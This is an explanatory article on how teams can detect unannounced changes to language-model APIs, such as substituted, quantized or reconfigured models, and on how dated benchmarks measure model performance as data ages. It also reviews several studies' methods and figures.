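Monitors that compare incoming messages do not detect changes in the model that answers them. Many teams use a language model through a provider's API and cannot see what runs on the provider's servers. The provider can put a new version behind the same name. It can quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. It can also replace the serving software or edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X.

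A team can detect such changes by keeping the inputs fixed and comparing the outputs:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, ideally similar to those the application sends.
2. Send each prompt several times with the same settings and store the responses as the reference sample. A single response isn't enough because the model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, so even an unchanged model varies its answers.
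3. Repeat this later to get a current sample.
4. Measure the distance between the old and new responses to each prompt, average over prompts, and run a permutation test.

### The prime-number test of 2023

Early work compared scores on test questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered as separate snapshots. In the first version of the paper, they asked both versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

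All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but the test gave no evidence of lost ability. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing what it learned in its original training.

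Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are compatible because the reply had left out composites with a factor below 30. About 95% of composites in the range have such a factor, and the March version could recognise many of these easy cases. The June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in the March version. An application that relied on that instruction would have broken, even if a different prompt could have recovered the old performance.

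### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the responses themselves, so their test needs no correct answers. They use MMD, but replace the Gaussian kernel on embeddings with one that works directly on text. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, it counts the positions that hold the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

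Here $L$ is the maximum length, and special tokens pad shorter responses to that length. Responses to different prompts have a similarity of 0. If each word is a token, "the shop is closed today" and "the shop is open today" match in four of five positions, but "today the shop is closed" matches neither in any position.

This kernel is quick to compute and needs few samples, but it compares only how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose a model used to answer "yes, safe" or "no, harmful" equally often, and now answers "yes, harmful" or "no, safe" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the distance is 0 even though none of the old answers remain.

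Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With ten responses per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, its median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the original 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even though the test prompts were unrelated to code.

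In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints, covering four Llama models and nine providers. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

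A failed audit shows that the responses differ, but the difference may not matter to users. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass applies only to the prompts the auditor sampled.

### Tracking log probabilities

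Sampling whole responses every hour is expensive. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the one token the model happened to pick. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them in a test that sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token in return:

1. Send the prompt several times in each period and record the log probabilities.
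2. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, give it the lowest value in that list.
3. Average each token's log probability over the period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two periods' averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Shuffle the responses between the periods to obtain a p-value.

If three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 and now have −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3, the statistic is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged. Different servers and mixes of simultaneous requests affect the rounding.

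One arbitrary letter can be enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, which affects its response to almost any prompt. To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of their weights. The table shows how well each method distinguished the altered copies from the originals. Costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

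| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. The benchmark also consists largely of subtle changes, which are hard for Model Equality Testing to detect.

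One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Its figures imply a rate of about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year at companies that mainly host open-weight models, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. None of the changes has been confirmed. Of the four providers it reports contacting, two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

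The method depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and use the old model to answer it.

### Prompts that are nearly tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs only the tokens the model returns. At a temperature of 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model returns its most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. A small change to the weights usually doesn't change which token is most probable. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, rounding differences determine which one the model returns on each request, and even a tiny change to the weights can make it return the same one every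 time. The paper calls prompts that produce such ties border inputs.

One test for changes in a model uses very short prompts that produce more than one answer when each is sent three times. The test samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If an unchanged model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, it returns the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4. The probability that this happens by chance for all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%, so seeing it in all five at once is strong evidence that the model has changed.

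The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same price. In a separate search, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a model with twice as many parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name in requests.

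Both methods use only the first token, so they can miss a change that appears later, such as a setting that makes the model end its answers sooner. They can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no practical difference. It makes sense to run one of them often and, when it raises an alarm, rescore the model on labelled examples from the application.

### Finding out what changed

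Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitor complete short answers. Every few hours, their system sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and encodes the responses. For each prompt, it compares the old embeddings $X$ with the new ones $Y$ using the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

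where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent responses from the same periods. Like MMD, this compares distances across the samples with distances within them, but it has no bandwidth to choose. The system adds the distances for all the prompts, computes a p-value by permutation, and accumulates evidence over successive checks with a betting method. After an alarm, the latest sample becomes the new reference.

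In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues switched the model family, version, serving software or precision, and the system raised an alarm at the next check each time. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for long periods without changes.

Their results from real providers show that an alarm gives little information about its cause. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none. When another provider, Parasail, triggered an alarm in December, its staff confirmed that the outputs had changed without a new model, because they had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

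*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish a substituted model from a change of settings by estimating what share of the responses come from a different model. In tests where every response came from the altered source, its audit flagged 78% of substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The estimated shares separated substitutions from effort changes better, at 0.53 for a substitution and 0.14 for a change in effort.

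Partial substitution is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that sends a random share of requests to a cheaper model. If $P$ is the distribution of the promised model's responses, $R$ is that of the cheaper model's, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of requests redirected, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R,\; P\big) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(R,P)$$

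Redirecting 10% of requests to another model produces only 1% of the squared distance that full substitution would, so an auditor needs roughly 100 times as many responses to detect the change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore tests full and partial substitution separately, using 16 models from ten families.

### Two accounts from a provider

Accidental faults can also affect a small share of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September that year. The first sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August, then spread after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A faulty setting on another group of servers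 occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token.

By the formula above, sending 16% of requests to the faulty servers produces less than 3% of the squared distance that sending all of them would, and sending 0.8% produces less than 0.01%. The routing also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so an outside auditor might have seen the fault in nearly all responses or in none.

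Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports initially looked like ordinary complaints, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, this time in its coding product:

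- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the product respond faster. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

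Anthropic reports that none of these changes affected the API. A monitor that sent fixed prompts to the API would have detected no problem while users of the coding product got worse results. A monitor inside the product that started a new session for each prompt would still have missed the second fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Tests therefore have to use the product the way users do, including long sessions and pauses.

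### Classifiers that read another model's embeddings

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* warns that a model update can break a classifier that reads the model's embeddings. It reports that a shift of about 1° in the embeddings reduced a toxicity classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, while the average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

The paper simulated updates rather than testing an actual one. It trained a logistic regression on embeddings of online comments, each scaled to length 1, then altered the test embeddings in three ways and scaled them back to length 1. One simulation added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, another added the same small vector to every embedding, and the last rotated the embeddings. A single number, $\sigma$, set the strength of all three.

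The formulas in the paper's appendix don't support the figure of 1° for Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, the noise vector has a typical length of

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is $\arctan(0.60)$, or about 31°. The same $\sigma$ therefore stands for very different amounts of movement:

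| Simulated update, $\sigma$ = 0.02 | Distance moved before rescaling | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 31° |
| One fixed direction | 0.02 | 1° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 2° |

The paper reports that all three brought the AUC to between 46% and 52% at the highest strength. For the fixed direction, this conflicts with the paper's own equations. The classifier gives an embedding $z$ the score $w^\top z + b$, and adding $\sigma v$ to every embedding changes the score to

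$$w^\top (z + \sigma v) + b = (w^\top z + b) + \sigma\, w^\top v$$

The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change their ranking, and AUC depends only on the ranking. Scaling back to length 1 disturbs the ranking slightly, but for a random direction the scaling factor varies by about 1% or less between comments. Accuracy could still collapse if the added constant pushed most scores to one side of the threshold, but moving the threshold would fix that. A fall in AUC to chance suggests that the experiment differed from what the equation describes.

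The appendix explains the collapse under Gaussian noise with a signal-to-noise ratio. For a comment with a score of 1, it calculates a ratio of $1/(896 \times 0.02^2) \approx 2.79$ and assumes that classification fails below 3. But a ratio of 2.79 means the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.6, which would change the sign of a score of 1 only about 5% of the time. The collapse could still be real if the classifier's weights were larger than the appendix assumes. In that case, it would show that the classifier fails under a shift of 31°, which is much less surprising than failure at 1°.

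The paper acknowledges that its simulations may not resemble real updates, and lists the size of the drift in production as unknown. Its advice to retrain the classifier after every update is still reasonable, because the embeddings of two versions can be incompatible. A test on real successive versions would need these steps:

1. Encode the same labelled messages with both versions, using the same layer, pooling and scaling. Include small updates, such as a further round of fine-tuning, as well as major releases.
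2. Measure the angle between each message's old and new embeddings.
3. Train the classifier on the old embeddings and test it, unchanged, on held-out messages encoded by each version. Report AUC separately from accuracy at the old threshold.
4. Train a second classifier on the new embeddings. If it performs as well as the first did originally, the new version has kept the information but moved it.
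5. Encode the messages twice with the old version on different hardware, to measure how much the embeddings vary without an update.

The paper also claims that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. The difference could instead come from model size, because the paper compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion. A fair test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

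## How benchmarks measure performance across time

Temporal robustness is how well a fixed model keeps its performance on later data. Researchers measure it with time-split benchmarks, whose dated items let them score a model separately on each month or year.

### Why a random split hides ageing

The usual way to test a model is to hold out a random part of the labelled data. Suppose a company has labelled messages from 2020 to 2024 and launched its app in 2024. A random split puts messages about the app in both the training and test sets, so the classifier has already learned about the app before it is tested. If the company had trained the classifier at the end of 2023, the training data would have contained no messages about using the app. A time split reproduces that situation by training only on messages from before a chosen date and testing on later ones.

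In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much a language model's test results depend on whether its training text includes documents from the test period. They used two collections of news articles (WMT and the larger CustomNews) and one of scientific abstracts. For each collection, they trained two models with 287 million parameters each on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019, as it would under a random split. They then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 unseen documents from 2018 and 2019.

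The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Collection | Training text to 2017 | Training text to 2019 | Increase from the time split | Share of the second model's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% | 6% |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% | 35% |
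| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% | 15% |

The perplexity gap between the two models was widest where the second model was trained on the largest amount of recent text, so its size partly reflects how fast each collection was growing. The gap also widened over the test period in all three collections. Some months have longer documents, which raise any model's perplexity, so a fixed model's scores can change from month to month for reasons unrelated to its age. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore always compared the two models on the same month.

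### A table of training and test periods

Write $A(s,t)$ for the score in period $t$ of a model trained on data up to period $s$. The scores form a table with one row for each model and one column for each test period. Suppose two complaint classifiers have these accuracies:

| | Tested on 2022 data | Tested on 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to 2022 | 90 | 80 |
| Trained to 2024 | – | 82 |

The *raw decline* is the fall along one row, $A(s,s) - A(s,t)$, which is 90 − 80 = 10 points. The *gap to a freshly trained model* is the difference within one column, $A(t,t) - A(s,t)$, which is 82 − 80 = 2 points. The two are related by

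$$A(s,s) - A(s,t) = \big[A(s,s) - A(t,t)\big] + \big[A(t,t) - A(s,t)\big]$$

Of the 10-point decline, 2 points are due to the model's age. The other 8 come from harder data, since even a model trained on 2024 messages scores only 82 on them. A team that looked only at the raw decline might pay for retraining in the hope of recovering all 10 points, but retraining would recover only 2.

This division is valid only if the two models are identical except for the dates of their training data. If the 2024 classifier had been trained on half as many labelled messages, its score of 82 would be too low a standard, and some of the drop caused by the older model's age would be wrongly attributed to harder data.

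*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) includes two tasks that show how far the two measures can differ. In the first, a classifier predicts from a politician's tweet whether the politician is a Republican or a Democrat. In the second, a classifier labels terms in computer-science abstracts by type, such as method, task or metric. Both tasks are scored by macro F1.

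| Task | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Raw decline | Gap to fresh model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party (2015 and 2020) | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 43.0 | 29.6 |
| Scientific terms (1980–1999 and 2010–2016) | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 10.7 | 15.3 |

The 2020 tweets were harder to classify, so the raw decline is 13.4 points larger than the loss due to the model's age. The newer abstracts were easier, so the raw decline on them is 4.6 points smaller than the loss due to age. If later data are easy enough, a model's score can stay level even when the loss due to age is large.

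A third measure, the area under the curve over time, summarises a whole row. Suppose the 2022 classifier scored 90 in 2022, 85 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. Joining the scores with straight lines gives an area of (90 + 85)/2 + (85 + 80)/2 = 170, or an average of 85 over the two years. If the 2023 score were 81 instead, the raw decline would be the same but the average would be 83. The area suits a team that plans to leave a model in place for a known period. It increases with a higher starting score as well as a slower decline, and it doesn't separate the effect of the model's age from the effect of harder test data.

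Luu and colleagues wanted one number for how fast a task ages. They fixed the test period $t$, varied the training period $t'$, and computed

$$D(t' \to t) = -\big(S_{t'\to t} - S_{t\to t}\big) \times \operatorname{sign}(t' - t)$$

where $S_{t'\to t}$ is the same quantity as $A(t',t)$, except that each model's training data come from the single period $t'$. The sign makes losses negative for older training data and positive for newer training data, so that a straight line can fit both sides. Suppose models trained on each year from 2018 to 2022 score as follows on 2020 data:

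| Training year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 2020 data | 70 | 76 | 80 | 77 | 72 |
| $D$ | −10 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The degradation score for 2020 is the slope of the best-fitting line, which rises by 4.3 points a year. The final score is the average of the degradation scores for all the test periods. Because every model is tested on the same data, differences in difficulty between years cannot distort the result.

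However, the score gives equal weight to models trained on data from after the test period, which never happens in deployment. For the political tweets, the 2015 model fell 29.6 points short on 2020 data, while the 2020 model fell 45.6 points short on 2015 data. Averaging both directions would overstate how much performance a deployed classifier loses.

### Predicting later text

Benchmarks test at least three abilities: predicting later text, knowing later facts, and performing an unchanged task on later inputs. A model can lose one of these abilities and keep another, so "going out of date" can mean different things.

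The perplexity results of Lazaridou and colleagues concern the first ability. Performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were common in the test articles but rare or absent in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent in a 2018 poisoning case. On the WMT news, the older model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 overall.

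Most of the difficulty came from a word's first appearance in an article, where perplexity was 695. At the second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 if the first was still within the text the model could read, and rose to 2,719 if it was not. A model can evidently copy a new word from its prompt without learning it in training. The performance of a chatbot that receives the relevant document may therefore decline much less than its perplexity on recent news would suggest.

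Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a model with 448 million parameters. It predicted the text 5.5% better overall, but got worse with time at about the same rate as the smaller model. By the end of 2019, the smaller model with recent training data predicted better than the larger one. They concluded that size alone does not solve the problem. But the larger model had only 60% more parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with a thousand times as many.

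### Knowing later facts

A model without access to documents has no information about who won an election held after its training data end. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the effect of this limit with 438 questions about who held a given government post in a given month of 2019. They trained models on news up to the end of each year from 2012 to 2019, then taught each model the question format using questions about 2011. The earlier the training data ended, the fewer questions about 2019 the model answered correctly. All the models answered the same questions, which fill one column of the $A(s,t)$ table, so question difficulty did not vary between models.

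*StreamingQA* (2022) covers a much wider range of facts. It draws on 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020, and its test set has about 36,000 questions, some written by people and some generated by a model. Each question has both the date on which it is supposedly asked and the publication date of its source article, so a tester can tell old knowledge from new. A question asked in 2020 about a 2009 article tests whether the model has kept an old fact, while one about a 2020 article tests whether it has learned a recent one.

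Writing dated questions takes a lot of work. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by comparing consecutive snapshots of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, a database of structured facts. Changes in Wikipedia serve as training text, and Wikidata supplies the test questions. If a country gets a new prime minister between two snapshots, a question about the prime minister tests whether the model has learned the change. A question about the country's capital, which has stayed the same, tests whether the model has retained older facts. Researchers can repeat this with each new pair of snapshots, but the test covers only facts that Wikidata's editors have recorded.

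Law is a harder case because the correct answer may depend on an old version of a rule even after the rule has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German statutes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 697 candidate questions from dated versions of six statutes, and three legal reviewers rejected more than half, often because the amendment did not change the answer.

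In 115 of the questions, the law had changed after November 2024, later than the tested models' training data. In one, a tenant uses email in February 2025 to object to an eviction. The objection is valid because parliament had dropped the requirement for a signed letter, effective 1 January 2025. The other 197 questions depend on earlier law that has since changed. In one of these, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful then but has been allowed for some traffic offences since August 2017.

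The models answered alone, with web search, or with a retrieval system that read the date in the question and supplied only the provisions in force on that date. The table gives the share of answers whose legal outcome was fully correct, excluding 84 questions that combined several provisions.

| Type of question | Model | Alone | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
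| Law changed after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| Older law applies | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| Older law applies | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The scores in the first two rows do not show that the models partly know the new law. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would get about half of them right. By design, the old rule also leads to the wrong answer, so models that often apply it would be expected to score below half. A second language model graded the reasoning and gave none of the 230 unaided answers in these rows full marks.

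The share of the failure that comes from the cutoff is harder to determine. Prior and colleagues did not ask the models about provisions that had stayed the same, so there is no baseline $A(s,s)$. Without legal texts to consult, the models also did badly on older law, much of which their training data probably covered. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in choosing and applying the right version of a rule, whatever its date. The instructions make the cause even harder to isolate, because they told every model to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient. A model answering alone had no texts, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions.

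Web search helped unevenly. With search, the models scored 20 to 24 points out of 100 lower on questions set before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current version of a statute.

### Performing the same task on later inputs

Other tasks, such as answering questions about a passage in the prompt, require no new facts because the passage contains the information the model needs. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009. A model trained on news through 2008 and one trained on news through 2009 both got an F1 score of 0.47. One year is a short gap, but the same kind of model's performance had dropped considerably on the questions about officials.

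Classification can still suffer, because the words that identify a class may change even if the task does not. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, always with the same amount of training data for each period within a task. Their degradation scores give the average points lost per year:

| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
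| Summarising a news article | 1.38 |
| How a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Type of a name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The scores for summaries use a different scale from the rest, so they aren't strictly comparable. Twitter's language was changing in both tweet tasks, but performance declined eight times as fast on one as on the other, so a team cannot predict from the source of its text alone how fast its classifier will degrade.

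The 2015 classifier's score of 48.4 on tweets from 2020 is about what random guessing would score. Label shift is part of the reason. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. The presidency had also changed parties. A tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020, so a classifier that had learned the 2015 pattern would have done worse than guessing on such tweets.

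*Wild-Time* (2022) tests whether a better training method can prevent such losses. It has six tasks from five datasets, in areas that include face recognition, news and healthcare. The largest text dataset contains two million paper titles from the preprint server arXiv, dated from 2007 to 2022, which a model must sort into 172 subject categories. Each title has the date of the paper's latest update, so a 2010 paper revised in 2018 counts as 2018 data, which blurs the boundaries between years.

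The benchmark compares 13 training methods, including several designed to learn only the features of the data that stay the same over time. On every task, models did much worse on later data than on data from their training period. No method was consistently more robust than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on past examples. This comparison between methods is more reliable than the measured size of the declines, because all the methods were tested on the same later data, while each decline may partly reflect a change in how difficult the data is.

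### Classifiers that face an adversary

Drift is likely to be faster when somebody is trying to cause it. Some malware generates thousands of random-looking domain names and tries them until it finds one its operators can use to send instructions. Network defenders train classifiers to tell these names from legitimate ones, and malware authors change their algorithms to evade the classifiers. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected 149 million malicious and 49 million legitimate names from 2017 to 2025.

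In their first experiment, they trained three existing classifiers separately on each year, using 1.5 million names of each kind, and tested every version on its own year and all later ones. This fills in the $A(s,t)$ table except where the training year comes after the test year. The classifiers missed a larger share of malicious names as the gap between training and test years widened. Versions trained on recent years started with low error rates, so later names were not simply harder to recognise, but these versions also got worse within a year or two.

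In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained all the classifiers on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. The table compares a 2016 neural network called MIT, their new classifier, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B language model.

| Classifier | Missed in 2020 | Missed in 2025 | False alarms in 2020 | False alarms in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.0% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
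| Lee and colleagues' classifier | 4.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.1% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% |

Llama 3 has by far the smallest decline but also by far the most errors. Ranking these classifiers by raw decline would put the worst one first, so benchmarks need to report scores alongside decline.

Lee and colleagues' own classifier processes each name both as single characters and as fragments of words, and learns the usual structure of names from unlabeled examples before training on labeled ones. It missed 14.4% of names from the 83 malware families that appeared only after its training period, nearly three times its overall miss rate of 5.2%. The three older classifiers in the comparison each missed more of the names from these families.

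False alarms rose unevenly. Between 2023 and 2024, the rate went from 4.0% to 8.8% for the new classifier and roughly doubled for most of the others. Lee and colleagues attribute this to new naming habits among legitimate sites, but their data collection could also explain some of the increase. Lee and colleagues took legitimate names from two lists of popular websites, one of which closed in 2022, and the number of entries they added each year dropped from about 16 million in 2022 to under 2 million in 2024. The number of malware families in the data also rose from 81 to 148 in 2024, so that year's rise in missed names may not reflect a burst of activity by malware authors.

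### Updating a model without losing the old data

Once a benchmark has shown a decline, researchers can use it to test remedies. Each model update adds a row to the table. Scores for periods before the update show what the model has forgotten, the score for the period of the update shows what it has learned, and scores for later periods show how long the improvement lasts.

Further training on recent unlabelled text avoids the cost of labelling new data, but it may improve a classifier only slightly. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it on labelled tweets from 2015. This raised its score on 2020 data only from 48.4 to 50.8, compared with 78.0 when it was fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2020. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training a language model on news as it arrived. Its perplexity on new words fell by 40%, but its overall perplexity fell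 by only 1%, and it became worse at predicting older text.

Jang and colleagues got a better result for facts by continuing to train a model on only the parts of Wikipedia that had changed, using methods designed to limit forgetting. This matched or beat training on the entire new snapshot, with a twelfth of the computation.

*TiC-LM* (2025) tests the same idea at the scale of general pretraining. It uses 114 successive dumps of Common Crawl, the web archive, to simulate repeatedly updating one model as new web text arrives. Its tests include an extended version of TemporalWiki that covers general language as well as facts. According to Thomas and colleagues, one of its findings is that mixing older text into each update helps the model retain earlier knowledge, but the best proportion of old to new text depends on the subject area. Developers who rely on a benchmark with a single subject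 could therefore choose the wrong mixture for a general model.

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of updating domain-name classifiers each year, retraining from scratch on all the data so far or making a single pass over the latest year's data. Both reduced the decline, but the single pass took less computation and generally gave higher F1 scores. Both need correct labels for the latest year. Malware researchers can get these by running the malware's own algorithm, but most other teams have no comparable way to get them.

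### Which results hold for current models

Most of the early experiments used models that are very small by present standards, and later work has repeated only some of them. The best-supported result is that models predict text less well the further it is from their training period. Thomas and colleagues found this again in 2026, but their single-year models had 411 million parameters, about as many as the larger model of Lazaridou and colleagues. *TiC-LM* cites a 2024 study which found that publicly available language models did worse on Wikipedia, news, code documentation and scientific papers from after their cutoffs.

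The statute questions put to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 also provide recent evidence that models lack facts from after their cutoffs. To address whether performance declines more slowly in better models, Prior and colleagues cite FreshBench, a benchmark built from dated papers, news and Wikipedia edits. In its tests, newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster. This is consistent with the early finding that size did not slow the decline, although newer models differ from older ones in much more than size.

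The classification results have had a weaker test. In their work on forecasting scores, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open-weight model configurations on twelve dated datasets, including *StreamingQA* and the paper titles from *Wild-Time*. They also ran two versions of GPT-5.6 on StreamingQA. The StreamingQA data end in 2020 and the paper titles in 2022. GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so all the StreamingQA news is probably from before its cutoff. Its scores rise on the later news in that dataset, but this doesn't show how well it performs on news from after its training.

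Thomas and colleagues also prompted existing models, whereas Luu and colleagues had trained a new classifier for each period. The rerun therefore shows how scores vary along one row of the table but cannot compare scores within a column. It also did not repeat Wild-Time's comparison of 13 training methods.

For the largest commercial models, nobody outside the developer can fill in a column. That requires two versions of the same model that differ only in cutoff, and companies don't sell such pairs. A tester can use the provider's next model as a substitute for $A(t,t)$, but that model usually differs in size and training method as well as cutoff. The cutoff may also be uncertain. Prior and colleagues left DeepSeek out of their post-cutoff questions because they could find no reliable cutoff date for it.

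## What can create or hide a decline on a dated benchmark

Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly for every month up to its training cutoff, and 60% for every month after it. The drop could come from ageing, where the later questions need facts or words the model never learned, or from contamination, where some of the earlier questions were in the training data. If the model's real ability is 60% throughout but it has memorized the answers to a quarter of the earlier questions, it scores 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70% on them. The same drop can also appear if the benchmark's writers changed their method around the cutoff, for example by offering four possible answers instead of two, or if the subject matter became harder in later years.

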